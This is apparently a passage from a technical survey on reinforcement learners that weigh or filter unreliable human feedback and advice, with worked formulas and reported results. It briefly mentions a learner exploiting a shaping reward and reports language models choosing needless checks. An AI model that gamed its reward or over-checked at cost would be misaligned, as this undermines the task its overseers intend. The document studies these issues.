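CLEAR, the later filter by Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, uses the learning curve to classify feedback as correct or incorrect. *Using Learning Curve Predictions to Learn from Incorrect Feedback* reports a human study in which CLEAR raised the share of correct feedback from 57.5% to 65%.

This gain can cut the number of labels a learner needs by about three quarters. Suppose a learner uses the Policy Shaping formula and must reach a 95% probability that an action is good. It needs ten more approvals than disapprovals without the filter ($C = 0.575$), and five more with it ($C = 0.65$). A good action gains an average of 0.15 net approvals per label without the filter and 0.30 with it. The learner therefore needs about 67 labels on that action without the filter and about 17 with it.

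The calculation assumes that the remaining errors are independent and that the filter doesn't discard many labels. Even after filtering, more than a third of the feedback was wrong.

### Training a second learner without the teacher

Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *TGRL*, compare two learners directly. In their method, Teacher Guided Reinforcement Learning, the main learner uses both the reward and a teacher, while an auxiliary learner uses only the reward. The teacher is a program that can name an action in any state, and the main learner pays a penalty for departing from its choices. The objective is

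$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) + \alpha J_I(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_R(\pi) \ge J_R(\pi_R)$$

Here $\pi$ is the main learner's policy and $\pi_R$ is the policy of the auxiliary learner, which has no teacher. $J_R$ is the expected total environment reward, with later rewards discounted, and $J_I$ measures agreement with the teacher. The constraint requires the main learner's $J_R$ to be at least as high as the auxiliary learner's.

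TGRL enforces this by adjusting the teacher's weight, which is $\alpha/(1+\lambda)$. After each round of training, it updates $\lambda$ with a step size $\mu$ and never lets it fall below zero:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \mu\,\big[J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_R)\big]$$

Suppose $\alpha = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 0.05$, so the teacher's weight is 0.5. If the main learner is ahead by 10 points, $\lambda$ falls to 0.5 and the weight rises to 0.67. If it is behind by 10 points, $\lambda$ rises to 1.5 and the weight falls to 0.4. The paper's pseudocode has the opposite sign, which would give a harmful teacher more weight, but its derivation and explanation support the version above.

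Measuring both policies afresh at every update would take many episodes. TGRL instead collects half its episodes with each learner, stores them together and estimates the difference from the stored actions:

$$J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^t\big(A_{\pi_R}(s,a) - A_{\pi}(s,a)\big)\big]$$

The advantage $A_\pi(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than what policy $\pi$ does on average in state $s$. If the stored actions improve more on the auxiliary policy than on the main policy, the main policy is better.

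In the hardest test, a simulated robot hand had to turn a pen to a target position using only its touch and joint sensors. The teacher, which could also see the pen's position and speed, succeeded 78% of the time. A learner that used only the reward succeeded 47% of the time, and one that only imitated the teacher, 54%. TGRL succeeded 73% of the time.

The teacher was right, but the imitator did badly because it lacked the teacher's information. Shenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a maze called Tiger Door, where a goal and a trap swap places at random. The teacher can see which is which, so it heads straight for the goal. The learner has to touch a button first to reveal the goal, but the teacher never demonstrates this, so an imitator reaches the goal only half the time.

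A rival method, ADVISOR, relies less on the teacher in states where an imitator can't reproduce the teacher's choices. In Tiger Door, this happens only where the path splits, after the learner has passed the turn towards the button. TGRL solves the maze because it compares overall results and doesn't need to find where following the teacher goes wrong.

TGRL's weight therefore measures how much a teacher helps this learner at this stage, and even a perfectly accurate teacher can have a low weight. In the pen task, the weight started high and fell during training, although the teacher stayed the same. The adaptive weight worked better than any fixed weight the researchers tried.

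*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) suggests the opposite schedule. A robot learned from feedback decoded from people's brain activity and did best with a fixed weight of 0.7, but the researchers propose starting lower and increasing the weight as learning progresses. TGRL does not require choosing a schedule in advance.

TGRL can also learn from weak teachers. It solved Tiger Door in every attempt with a teacher that succeeded only 40% of the time. In Lava Crossing, a harder task, its success rate was 65% when the teacher's was 40%, and 97% when the teacher's was 80%.

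A learner without a teacher never succeeded in Lava Crossing, which exposes a weakness in the method. If the auxiliary learner earns almost no reward, even a poor teacher can pass the comparison. Sharing stored episodes helps the auxiliary learner, but it also gives that learner experience the teacher influenced, so the comparison can understate the teacher's contribution.

TGRL also uses the same weight for everything the teacher says, so it can't give the teacher's advice more weight in some states than in others. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest a state-dependent weight as future work. The weight can't be negative, so TGRL can ignore a teacher who is reliably wrong but can't learn from the reverse of their advice.

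### Giving each state and action its own weight

An earlier method already had such a weight. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start with an extra reward $f(s,a)$ that a designer hopes will help. Their method, BiPaRS, learns a weight $z(s,a)$ for it and trains the policy on the sum

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z(s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

A weight above 1 amplifies the extra reward, a weight of zero ignores it and a negative weight reverses it. The learner could easily game this sum if it chose the weights to maximise it, so BiPaRS has two levels:

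$$\max_{z}\; J_r(\pi_z) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_z = \arg\max_{\pi} J_{\tilde r}(\pi)$$

The lower level finds a policy that maximizes the modified reward. The upper level chooses the weights that make this policy earn the most environment reward. If the extra reward led the learner to keep moving one object in and out of a bin, as in the earlier example, the environment total of −110 would count against the weights that caused it.

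Training a new policy for every possible set of weights would be far too slow, so BiPaRS alternates between small updates to the policy and to the weights. One version calculates how the last policy update would have changed if the weights had been different. In simplified form, with a separate weight for each state-action pair and only the immediate extra reward, the change is

$$\Delta z(s,a) \propto f(s,a)\;\, g(s,a)\cdot \nabla J_r$$

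The vector $g(s,a)$ is the direction in which the policy's parameters move to make the action more likely, and $\nabla J_r$ is the direction that increases the environment reward. If the two directions agree, their product is positive, so a signal's weight rises when it gives the action a bonus and falls when it gives a penalty. If a signal keeps penalising a good action, its weight can fall below zero, which turns the penalty into a bonus.

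Hu and colleagues tested this on a cart that has to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The environment reward was −1 when the pole fell and zero otherwise. With a helpful extra reward for pushing in the right direction, the weights rose from 1 to 1.5 in one version of BiPaRS and to 1.8 in another. In the task with a fixed set of pushes, a learner without the extra reward kept the pole up for about 170 steps, and BiPaRS kept it up for almost 200.

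The researchers then penalised the right pushes. A learner that simply added this penalty to its reward did badly throughout. In BiPaRS, the weights became negative. Two of its three versions lasted about 180 steps in the task with continuous actions, close to the result for a learner that never received the harmful signal. A new learner that started with these weights learned faster and ended up better than one without any extra signal. Reversing the signal therefore made it useful, but learning to reverse it took most of a training run.

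Agents learned faster with a single weight for the whole task than with BiPaRS when the signal was entirely helpful or entirely harmful. When the signal was helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for one leaning left, the single weight did worse and BiPaRS did best. State-dependent trust is therefore worth using only if the teacher's accuracy varies with the state.

These extra rewards came from formulas, and no person gave feedback during training. To use a person's feedback instead, a designer would first have to turn it into a function that covers states the person hasn't judged, for example with a model like TAMER's.

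Later methods keep the two levels but change how the upper one works. In *Reward Training Wheels* (2025), a second reinforcement learner sets the weights of several extra rewards for a robot. It observes the robot's performance and receives the robot's main task reward as its own. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates the extra reward by a separate validation score, so that the upper level doesn't rely only on performance in the training environments.

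The two-level objective can also be ambiguous. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective has a clear value only if the modified reward has one best policy, or if all its best policies earn the same environment reward. If an extra reward makes two routes equally attractive but only one leads to the goal, the same weights could look good or bad depending on which route the learner takes.

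### Telling the learner how accurate the teacher is

Deep Policy Shaping, by Wei and colleagues, also works in continuous states, but it doesn't judge the teacher at all. It needs the teacher's accuracy, $C$, in advance. A neural network predicts the probability $y$ that an action is among the best in a state, which lets it apply feedback from one state to similar ones. The network learns by minimising $-\log L$, where

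$$L = \begin{cases} yC + (1-y)(1-C) & \text{after praise} \\ y(1-C) + (1-y)C & \text{after criticism} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the network gives an action a 90% chance of being good and the teacher criticises it. With $C = 1$, $L$ is 0.1 and the loss is 2.30. With $C = 0.75$, $L$ is 0.3 and the loss is 1.20, so the criticism changes the network less. As in the original Policy Shaping, feedback has no effect at $C = 0.5$.

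Wei and colleagues compared the method with Arakawa and colleagues' DQN-TAMER on the simulated two-joint arm. The simulated teacher gave feedback every ten steps and stopped after 10,000 steps. The table shows how much more or less reward each method earned than a learner without a teacher.

| Correct feedback | Deep Policy Shaping, average of 100 random settings | DQN-TAMER, average of 100 random settings | Deep Policy Shaping, best of ten settings | DQN-TAMER, best of ten settings |
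|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +16% | +5% | +35% | +25% |
| 75% | +4% | +1% | +15% | +1% |
| 60% | −2% | −6% | +6% | +11% |

The averages are a better guide for new users because tuning a method takes a lot of human feedback. The only significant changes in these averages were Deep Policy Shaping's gain with perfect feedback and DQN-TAMER's loss at 60%. Knowing $C$ seems to have limited the damage from a poor teacher.

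With the best settings, Deep Policy Shaping's 15% gain with 75% correct feedback was significant in the direct comparison, although the overall test across all three methods narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.054$). The best-of-ten results also seem to depend partly on luck, because DQN-TAMER gained more with 60% correct feedback than with 75%, which is hard to explain in any other way.

The people in the CLEAR study were right 57.5% of the time, below the lowest level in this table. For teachers like them, a correct value of $C$ may help little, and a method that can identify some of the wrong labels is more useful. But Wei and colleagues did not test their method with real people or with an incorrect value of $C$.

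### How long it takes to judge a teacher

Deep Policy Shaping can use feedback immediately, whereas judging feedback by whether learning improves may take many episodes. Suppose a teacher raises the average total reward per episode by 10 points, and the totals have a standard deviation of 40. By the sample-size formula for comparing averages, the learner would need about 250 episodes with the teacher and 250 without to detect this improvement. The REPaIR simulations lasted only 100 episodes.

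The difference may also disappear before the learner can measure it. If both learners eventually master the task, they end with the same totals, even if the one with a teacher mastered it much sooner.

A second learner requires more training. TGRL uses half its episodes for the auxiliary learner, so in a 40-episode run like the cup robot's, the main learner would get only 20. In simulation, the extra training mostly takes computing time, but on a physical robot it also causes wear and requires supervision. BiPaRS doesn't use a second learner, but it has to train a weight function along with the policy, and its tests on the pole task took 1.2 million steps.

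Meanwhile, bad feedback continues to affect the learner. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, an extra reward encouraged a simulated hopping robot to use little force, which made it hop badly. Two versions of BiPaRS first reduced the force and only later increased it. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) describes a similar delay for a learner that takes advice from imperfect vision-language models. The learner gives more weight to advice that seems to lead to high rewards, but before its first success its estimates may be uninformative, so it imitates good and bad advice almost equally.

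Changing the weights faster wouldn't solve this, because a fast update reacts to chance differences between episodes and changes the reward while the policy is still adapting to the previous one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that adapt rewards or guidance during training, and finds that the relationship between the speed of adaptation and the stability of learning remains unresolved.

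A person's feedback may also change before the learner has finished evaluating it. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, asked 90 people to rate 200 short clips of a robot trying to press a button. The raters didn't know that the second 100 clips were the same as the first. The 45 people who could answer only "good" or "bad" gave a repeated clip the same answer 76.3% of the time on average.

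For 15 of those 45, the overall pattern of answers changed significantly between the two halves, although the session took only about half an hour. The robot behaved identically in both halves, so improvement in the robot can't explain the change. A trust score based on the first half of such a session could already be wrong in the second.

### Which feedback made the difference

Even a reliable measurement of a teacher's overall effect reveals little about individual labels. Suppose the 10-point improvement came from 100 equally useful labels, each worth 0.1 points. Detecting the effect of one label would take 10,000 times as many episodes as detecting the effect of all of them, or about 2.5 million with the label and 2.5 million without it. A teacher's good and bad labels can also cancel out, so that the teacher appears to have no effect even though filtering out the bad labels could make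 the teacher valuable.

Judging feedback by whether learning improves raises the credit assignment problem, this time for feedback instead of actions. BiPaRS reduces the problem by calculating how each weight affects a policy update, so it doesn't need a separate experiment for each label. But it still estimates the environment reward from noisy episodes, and the same function produces the weights for similar states, so a correction in one state can change the weight in another.

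Recent work on data attribution, which estimates how individual pieces of training data affect a model, takes a similar approach. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) introduced data attribution to reinforcement learning that collects data as it trains. It scores each record of the learner's experience by how that record affects a single round of policy updates. Removing the harmful records let the learner improve with less experience.

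A record can also affect learning long after that round, because it changes the policy and therefore the data the learner collects next. *RL-IF* (2026) estimates what would have happened over several rounds without one record. It separates the record's effect on the updates from its effect on later data, and uses the estimates to filter the learner's experience.

Both effects also matter for a teacher's feedback, because mistaken criticism can stop the learner from trying a good move again. A score based on one update would miss most of that harm. These methods score the learner's own experience, so using them to filter feedback would mean extending them to the teacher's labels.

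## How can advice given before an action be judged?

A filter like REPaIR can hold a piece of feedback until the episode ends, but a learner has to accept or reject advice before it acts. The learner also sees only the outcome of the action it takes, so if it rejects a suggestion to turn left and goes right, it doesn't find out what turning left would have earned.

Before acting on advice, the agent can check it against any record it has of earlier suggestions in the same state and how those episodes ended. It can also look for hesitation in the person giving the advice, or compare the suggestion with its own estimates of each action's value.

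### Three signs of bad advice

LUNAA, the method by Scherf and colleagues that borrows REPaIR's records, gives each suggestion three scores between 0 and 1. The consistency score uses up to ten of the most recent suggestions in the same state. If $n$ of the $N$ stored suggestions match the current one, $a$, then

$$c(s,a) = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{n/N - 0.5}{0.5}\right)$$

A suggestion made eight of the last ten times scores 0.6, and one made five times or fewer scores 0. The first suggestion in a state always scores 1, because there is no earlier suggestion for it to contradict. The score can also be unfair to a good adviser, because if the adviser alternates between two equally good actions, both score 0.

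Scherf and colleagues call the second score retrospective optimality, $o(s,a)$. It is REPaIR's rescaled best total, applied to suggested actions.

The third score, $b(s,a)$, measures hesitation. Part of it comes from the response time $T$, which runs from the moment the options appear on a screen until the person picks one:

$$h = 1 - \min\!\left(1,\; \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{T - T_{\min}}{T_{\max} - T_{\min}}\right)\right)$$

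With limits of 2 and 10 seconds, an answer after 4 seconds scores 0.75. A similar formula scores facial movement, which software measures from video. LUNAA can average the two scores, and it keeps a running average over repeated suggestions of the same action.

Trust in the suggestion is the lowest of the three scores, and it determines how often the learner rejects the advice:

$$t = \min(c,\, o,\, b), \qquad p_{\text{reject}} = \max(1 - t,\; q)$$

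Here $q$ is the learner's confidence in its own policy, which rises from 0 to 1 on a fixed schedule. If the scores are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.75, the learner rejects the suggestion 40% of the time early in training and 70% of the time once $q$ has reached 0.7. After a rejection, it follows its own policy. When the person is silent, it reuses the action they have suggested most in that state, with the same trust score. (One printed equation would make the learner reuse advice more often the less it trusts it, but the pseudocode has this the right way round.)

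Taking the minimum is cautious, since a single false alarm is enough for the learner to reject good advice. LUNAA also has no equivalent of REPaIR's inversion, because ruling out "up" does not identify which of the other three directions is right.

### A mistake the adviser keeps repeating

In the simulated grid world, the learner's reward was 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for walking into a fire and −1 for any other step. An episode ended after 15 steps. The learner received advice during the first 20 episodes, and the advice was wrong in one state. Scherf and colleagues compared LUNAA with a baseline in which the learner's confidence in its own policy grew over time by the same amount in every state.

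With only the consistency and outcome scores, LUNAA learned significantly faster than this baseline when the wrong suggestion varied at random among three actions. Each of these actions usually makes up less than half of the stored suggestions, so its consistency score soon falls to 0. When the wrong suggestion was always "up", its consistency score was perfect, and LUNAA did no better than the baseline ($p = 0.605$).

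The outcome score should have been low for the repeated mistake, but the fire extends the bottom of the scale and so raises the score. Suppose the recorded episode totals run from −100 to 94. If the learner wanders until time runs out, the episode totals about −15 and the bad advice scores 0.44. If the learner goes up, comes back and still reaches the goal with two wasted steps, the advice scores 0.99.

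Another problem is that the pseudocode stores the suggested action even when the learner did not take it. If the learner rejects "up", goes right and reaches the goal, the high total counts in favour of "up".

Adding the hesitation score solved the problem in simulation. The researchers drew scores between 0.8 and 1 for correct advice and between 0 and 0.2 for wrong advice, swapping the ranges 5% of the time. LUNAA then learned faster than the baseline, the version without hesitation and the learner without advice. But because the score separated right from wrong advice 95% of the time, the learner had little left to work out about which advice was correct.

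The effect of less accurate signals depended on the kind of error. LUNAA still beat learning without advice when the adviser seemed uncertain about half of the correct suggestions, but it learned more slowly than without advice when the adviser seemed certain about half of the wrong ones. Confident mistakes are therefore more harmful, and whether people make them is an empirical question.

### Do people hesitate when they are wrong?

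Scherf and colleagues tested this with 28 people who advised a robot on sorting objects into boxes. The correct box depended on an object's weight, which only the robot could sense. In one version, the objects and the box labels were blue or orange, so people assumed the robot should sort by colour and often suggested the wrong box.

The participants did not hesitate over these mistakes. When they got no feedback on the results, their median response time was 1.60 seconds for sorting advice, where they were wrong more often, and 1.81 seconds for the rest. When they learned after each episode whether the object had gone into the right box, they responded more slowly on sorting decisions than on the others.

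In another version, the participants knew that weight mattered but didn't know the limits between light, medium and heavy. They practised with containers full of either feathers or stones, and later also encountered unfamiliar ones, such as containers with a mixture of the two. The median response time was 2.56 seconds for sorting unfamiliar objects, 1.17 seconds for sorting familiar ones and 1.27 seconds for advice that didn't involve sorting. Response time is therefore a useful sign of uncertainty when people are aware that they don't know the answer.

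Even there, the difference had little effect on the formula's result. The median response-time score for unfamiliar objects was 0.83, and averaging it with the facial score raised it to 0.90. If the other two scores were 1, a learner early in training would reject a suggestion with that score only 10% of the time. Facial movement did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice, and the researchers had to exclude seven bearded participants from that analysis.

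The researchers also gave the recorded advice from the colour version to new learners for eight episodes. LUNAA, without the hesitation score, learned significantly faster than both the baseline and a learner without advice. Although people who sort by colour repeat the same mistake, their advice probably looked inconsistent because the robot's state included only the weight on its arm and the position of its gripper, not colour. When the robot held a heavy object, people sent it sometimes to the blue box and sometimes to the orange one. Correct advice would look inconsistent in the same way if it depended on something the robot could not see.

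A follow-up, *Are You Sure?* (Scherf, Gasche and colleagues, 2024), measured how well a machine can detect hesitation. In the study, 27 people answered questions such as which of two fruits is heavier, and rated their certainty after each answer. The average response took 2.98 seconds when people felt uncertain and 1.69 seconds when they felt certain. A classifier that used only response time identified uncertain answers with 71.3% accuracy. Facial expressions alone gave 56.3%, and the best combination, which also included speech, gaze and head movement, gave 72.5%. Ten human observers who watched the recordings averaged 69.6%.

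These figures concern whether people felt uncertain, and the researchers warn that this is not the same as being wrong. The signs of uncertainty also varied from person to person. Response time gave 88.8% accuracy for one participant but 62.9% for another, whose face, voice and movements were much more revealing. The classifier also scaled each measurement by that person's highest and lowest values over the whole session. A robot meeting someone for the first time would not have these values, even though hesitation cues are attractive mainly because they could give early warning.

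Hesitation can also mean that the options are about equally good. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) draws on research showing that people choose more slowly when their preference is weak. In that case, slow advice may often be wrong, but following it reduces reward only slightly. Response times are easy to collect, but *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that standard preference datasets for language models do not record them.

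A designer can also estimate an adviser's uncertainty without watching them. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people know most about what is near them. Their method splits each piece of advice into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and raises the uncertainty with distance. It then converts the result into a probability:

$$P = \text{belief} + \text{base rate} \times \text{uncertainty}$$

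With four possible actions, the base rate is 0.25. If an adviser strongly recommends a square at half the maximum distance, belief and uncertainty are both 0.5, so $P$ is 0.625. At the maximum distance, $P$ falls to 0.25, the same as with no advice. The learner merges these values into its policy before it starts exploring.

Even uncertain advice improved learning in their experiments. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025), a later paper on automated software modelling, argues that early, uncertain advice can be more useful than late, certain advice. But the method uses distance as a stand-in for accuracy, so it would give full weight to an adviser's confident mistake about their own square.

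### Inferring how good the adviser is

Advice can also be evidence about the world. In *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2022) give the example of air traffic control recommending a left turn to a pilot who knows another aircraft is to the left. The pilot can consider what would make the turn sensible, such as high ground ahead.

In their model, the program cannot fully observe its situation, so it keeps a probability for each possible state. It assumes that the adviser shares its goal and tends to suggest actions with high Q-values:

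$$P(\text{suggest } a \mid s, \lambda) = \frac{e^{\lambda Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda Q(s,a')}}$$

This is the error model that Milli and colleagues used for human orders, with $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$. An adviser with $\lambda = 0$ suggests actions at random, and one with a high $\lambda$ nearly always suggests the best action. In the 2022 paper, the designer had to set $\lambda$ in advance, much like $C$ in Policy Shaping.

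*Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) removed this requirement by making $\lambda$ another hidden part of the state. The program starts with a probability for each of several types of adviser and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every suggestion.

Suppose three actions have values of 5, 4 and 3, and the adviser is equally likely to be random ($\lambda = 0$) or moderately rational ($\lambda = 1$). The last column shows the probability, after one suggestion, that the adviser is moderately rational.

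| Value of the suggested action | Chance of this suggestion, random adviser | Chance of this suggestion, moderately rational adviser | Updated probability of a moderately rational adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Suggesting the worst action counts against the adviser more than suggesting the best one counts in their favour. After one of each, the probability is 0.35. It takes five suggestions of the best action in a row to raise it above 0.95. If all three actions had the same value, no suggestion would change the probability.

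In practice the program is also unsure about the state, so a surprising suggestion may mean that its belief about the state is wrong or that the adviser is unreliable. Suppose a program is searching for a target and believes there is an 80% chance that the target is to the north and a 20% chance that it is to the west. Moving in the right direction is worth 5, and moving in the wrong direction is worth 3. The adviser, who is again equally likely to be of either type, suggests west. The probability that the target is to the west rises from 20% to 36%, and the probability that the adviser is moderately rational falls from 50% to 35%. The program still goes north. If it had assumed that the adviser was moderately rational, the probability of west would have risen to 65%, and it would have gone west.

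### What the inference gained

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the method on two standard problems. In Tag, the program chases an opponent it can see only when both are in the same square. It loses 1 point for each move, gains 10 for a successful tag and loses 10 for a failed attempt. In RockSample, a robot uses an unreliable sensor to decide which rocks are worth collecting. The table gives average rewards when an adviser made a suggestion at every step. The last column is for a program that started with five possible values of $\lambda$: 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10.

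| Task | Adviser's true $\lambda$ | No advice | Always obeys | Assumes $\lambda = 5$ | Infers $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 1 | −10.7 | −13.7 | −9.7 | −8.0 |
| Tag | 2 | −10.7 | −7.7 | −5.1 | −5.0 |
| Tag | 5 | −10.7 | −3.3 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| RockSample | 1 | 21.6 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 23.6 |
| RockSample | 5 | 21.6 | 27.6 | 27.9 | 27.8 |

The weakest adviser in the table harmed a program that always obeyed but helped one that worked out how far to rely on the advice. Working this out mattered less with good advisers, for whom a fixed high level of trust worked equally well. It mattered more in RockSample than in Tag, because overestimating the adviser in RockSample was worse than having no adviser.

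These advisers were simulations that made errors in exactly the way the program assumed, which favours the method. Asmar and Kochenderfer therefore also tried an adviser in Tag that followed a simple rule, naming a direction only when the opponent was close to a wall and the program was not. The program averaged about −7.4 when it could ask this adviser for help, compared with −10.8 without advice.

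An adviser can also get worse, for instance through fatigue. One version of the program therefore assumed a 5% chance at every step that the adviser's type had changed. This version recovered faster when a good adviser became a poor one, but it also lost what it had learned about the adviser. After 33 steps without a new suggestion, about the length of one game of Tag, the probabilities it assigned to the adviser's possible types were almost even again.

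### What the program must already know

The inference depends on correct Q-values. Asmar and Kochenderfer calculated them in advance from a complete model of the task, including how the opponent moves, how accurate the sensor is and the reward for each action. A reinforcement learner usually has no such model and must learn the values by trial and error. If all its Q-values are still zero, every type of adviser is equally likely under this method to make any suggestion, so the learner can't tell a good adviser from a random one. The method is therefore better suited to a program that has a complete model but incomplete observations, such as one searching for a target, than to a learner that is just starting.

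The method also gives the adviser a single $\lambda$ for the whole task. Participants in the sorting study gave good advice about grasping and poor advice about boxes, so a single value would be wrong for both. LUNAA treats the two kinds of advice separately, but it needs repeated visits to each state. Asmar and Kochenderfer's program can use a suggestion in one state to judge the next suggestion in another.

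The five types also cannot represent an adviser who is reliably wrong or has a different goal. The 2022 paper describes its approach as robust to suboptimal suggestions but "not resilient to bad actors", because the program looks for a state of the world in which the bad advice would make sense. The 2025 method can at least classify the adviser as random. But if the reward is misspecified, the method may give the same label to a person who correctly advises against exploiting that reward.

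### When is advice worth asking for?

When advice takes time or money, the learner also has to decide whether to request it. A suggestion has immediate value only if it could change what the learner does. In the search example, going north without asking loses an average of 0.4 points, because there is a 20% chance of losing 2. Advice from a perfect adviser would therefore be worth 0.4 points, and advice from an adviser known to be moderately rational would be worth about 0.16. A single suggestion from an adviser who may equally well be random has no immediate value, because the learner would go north whatever the answer.

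Such a question could still teach the program something about the adviser. Asmar and Kochenderfer's program takes this into account when it plans, and in Tag, where asking used up a turn, it tested advisers and dropped the bad ones. With a random adviser, it asked an average of 0.33 times per game and scored −11.3, slightly worse than without advice, while a program that assumed $\lambda = 5$ asked 21.6 times and scored −15.0. With the best adviser, the program that inferred $\lambda$ asked three questions per game and scored −7.1. With the adviser whose $\lambda$ was 1, it asked 5.3 times and scored −11.0, so advice that had helped when asking didn't use up a turn no longer helped enough to make up for the lost turns.

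In RockSample, each question reduced the score by 1 point, and the program with inference never asked any. This was a mistake when the adviser was good, because a program that assumed $\lambda = 5$ scored 11.8 with the best adviser, compared with 10.2 without advice. The program with inference started out too uncertain about the adviser to ask questions, so it could not learn how good the adviser was.

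Language models more often make the opposite mistake of checking too much. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios in which they had to rely on, check or help an imperfect partner, with all probabilities and costs stated. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the optimal decision 99.0% of the time and the weakest 80.9%. Six of the seven repeatedly chose unnecessary tests. In one scenario, they chose a test with a cost of 0.30 that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 would have had no benefit even at zero cost.

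A learner without a model of the task has to use rougher rules. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) compares its own novelty-based rule with three others: asking from the start until a budget runs out, asking at random, and asking when the learner is uncertain. *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also uses uncertainty to decide when to reuse old advice instead of asking again.

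More elaborate rules have yet to show a clear advantage over asking early. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) describes a method that predicts the possible answers before asking and estimates how much each would improve the learner's decision. The method was tested on simple navigation tasks, with small language models as advisers. On one task, with the smaller adviser, a learner that never asked earned an average reward of 0.093 per episode. One that asked at every step earned 0.056, because it kept replacing its own improving choices with bad advice. The selective learner earned 0.122 and made 75 requests over 60 episodes, compared with about 3,400 for the one that always asked. On another task, the selective method brought no gain. There was also no significant difference between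 the selective method and a simple early schedule with the same number of requests.

Their learner also screened each answer before acting on it by checking whether the suggested action could be much worse than the alternatives. In a test where they corrupted half of the answers, the screen let through about 47% of the corrupted ones and 65% of the correct ones. Switching it off raised the average reward by 0.022 on one task and 0.026 on the other, although the 0.022 gain was barely distinguishable from chance. A screen can do more harm by rejecting a third of the good advice than it prevents by stopping bad advice.

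That result comes from tasks in which a wrong move does little lasting damage. When mistakes are irreversible, the learner can't test doubtful advice by trying it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) addresses this case with a mentor who shows what they would do whenever the learner asks. The method aims to bring the learner's performance close to the mentor's while its rate of asking falls to zero. Because the mentor sets the standard for good behaviour, the learner never has to judge the advice, but it may end up no better than the mentor.

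## What can a learner do without a reward it can trust?

A learner with no trusted reward can only compare feedback with other feedback or with its own behaviour. If it has several teachers, it can look for agreement among them, but this works only if reliable teachers outnumber consistently wrong ones. With one teacher, it can fit a model to the feedback and look for labels that don't match, which works only if the errors form no pattern of their own. It can also monitor how steadily its policy develops, which helps only if false signals disrupt learning more than true ones. The no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues implies that the learner must make some assumption of this kind.

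### Trust that can fall below zero

TriTrust-PBRL, the method by Hosseini and colleagues that reverses the preferences of a consistently wrong teacher, has no environment reward. Several teachers compare pairs of clips, and a neural network learns a reward function from their answers. Each teacher $k$ has a trust value $a_k$, which determines how likely the teacher is to prefer the first clip:

$$P(\text{teacher } k \text{ prefers clip 1}) = \sigma(a_k\,\Delta R), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

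Here $\Delta R$ is the learned reward of clip 1 minus that of clip 2. If $\Delta R$ is 2, a teacher with a trust of 1 has an 88% chance of preferring clip 1. The chance is 50% with a trust of 0 and 12% with a trust of −1.

Training adjusts the reward function and the trust values together to make the teachers' actual answers as probable as possible. If a teacher prefers clip 1 in a proportion $p$ of such comparisons, the average change in trust is

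$$\Delta a_k \propto \big(p - \sigma(a_k\,\Delta R)\big)\,\Delta R$$

If a teacher's trust is 0.5 and $\Delta R$ is 2, the formula predicts that they will choose the higher-reward clip 73% of the time. If they choose it 90% of the time instead, their trust rises to 1.1, where the prediction is also 90%. Trust falls to zero for a teacher who answers at random, and to −1.1 for one who chooses the higher-reward clip only 10% of the time. The published method then rescales the values so that the largest in magnitude is 1 or −1.

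In the simulations, a teacher who reversed a quarter of their answers ended with slightly positive trust. The formula also explains this result, because the teacher still agreed with the correct reward more often than not.

Trust also multiplies a teacher's influence on the reward function, so a teacher with zero trust has none.

### Why reliable teachers must outnumber wrong ones

The predicted probabilities depend only on the product of trust and reward difference. Flipping the sign of the reward function and of every trust value leaves this product unchanged, so both versions fit the data equally well.

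Suppose three people prefer clips of the robot grasping the cup, and a fourth prefers clips of it grasping the stapler. In one solution, the cup clips are worth 2 points more, the first three people have a trust of 1, and the fourth has a trust of −1. In the other, the stapler clips are worth 2 points more and all four trust values have the opposite sign. Both solutions give each person's answer a probability of 88%. More comparisons of this kind could not show which solution is right, but a robot trained on the second would pick up the stapler. Hosseini and colleagues proved that, if the teachers' comparisons overlap enough, this reversal is the only remaining ambiguity that affects the policy.

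TriTrust-PBRL resolves the ambiguity through its initial values. Every clip starts with a learned reward of zero and every teacher with the same trust, so the first update is in effect an equal vote. Whether or not it is right, the larger camp sets the direction of the reward function, trust in the teachers who agree with it rises, and their influence grows further.

Hosseini and colleagues tested this in simulations with a known reward function and no task. The table shows how often the method recovered the correct orientation over 200 runs.

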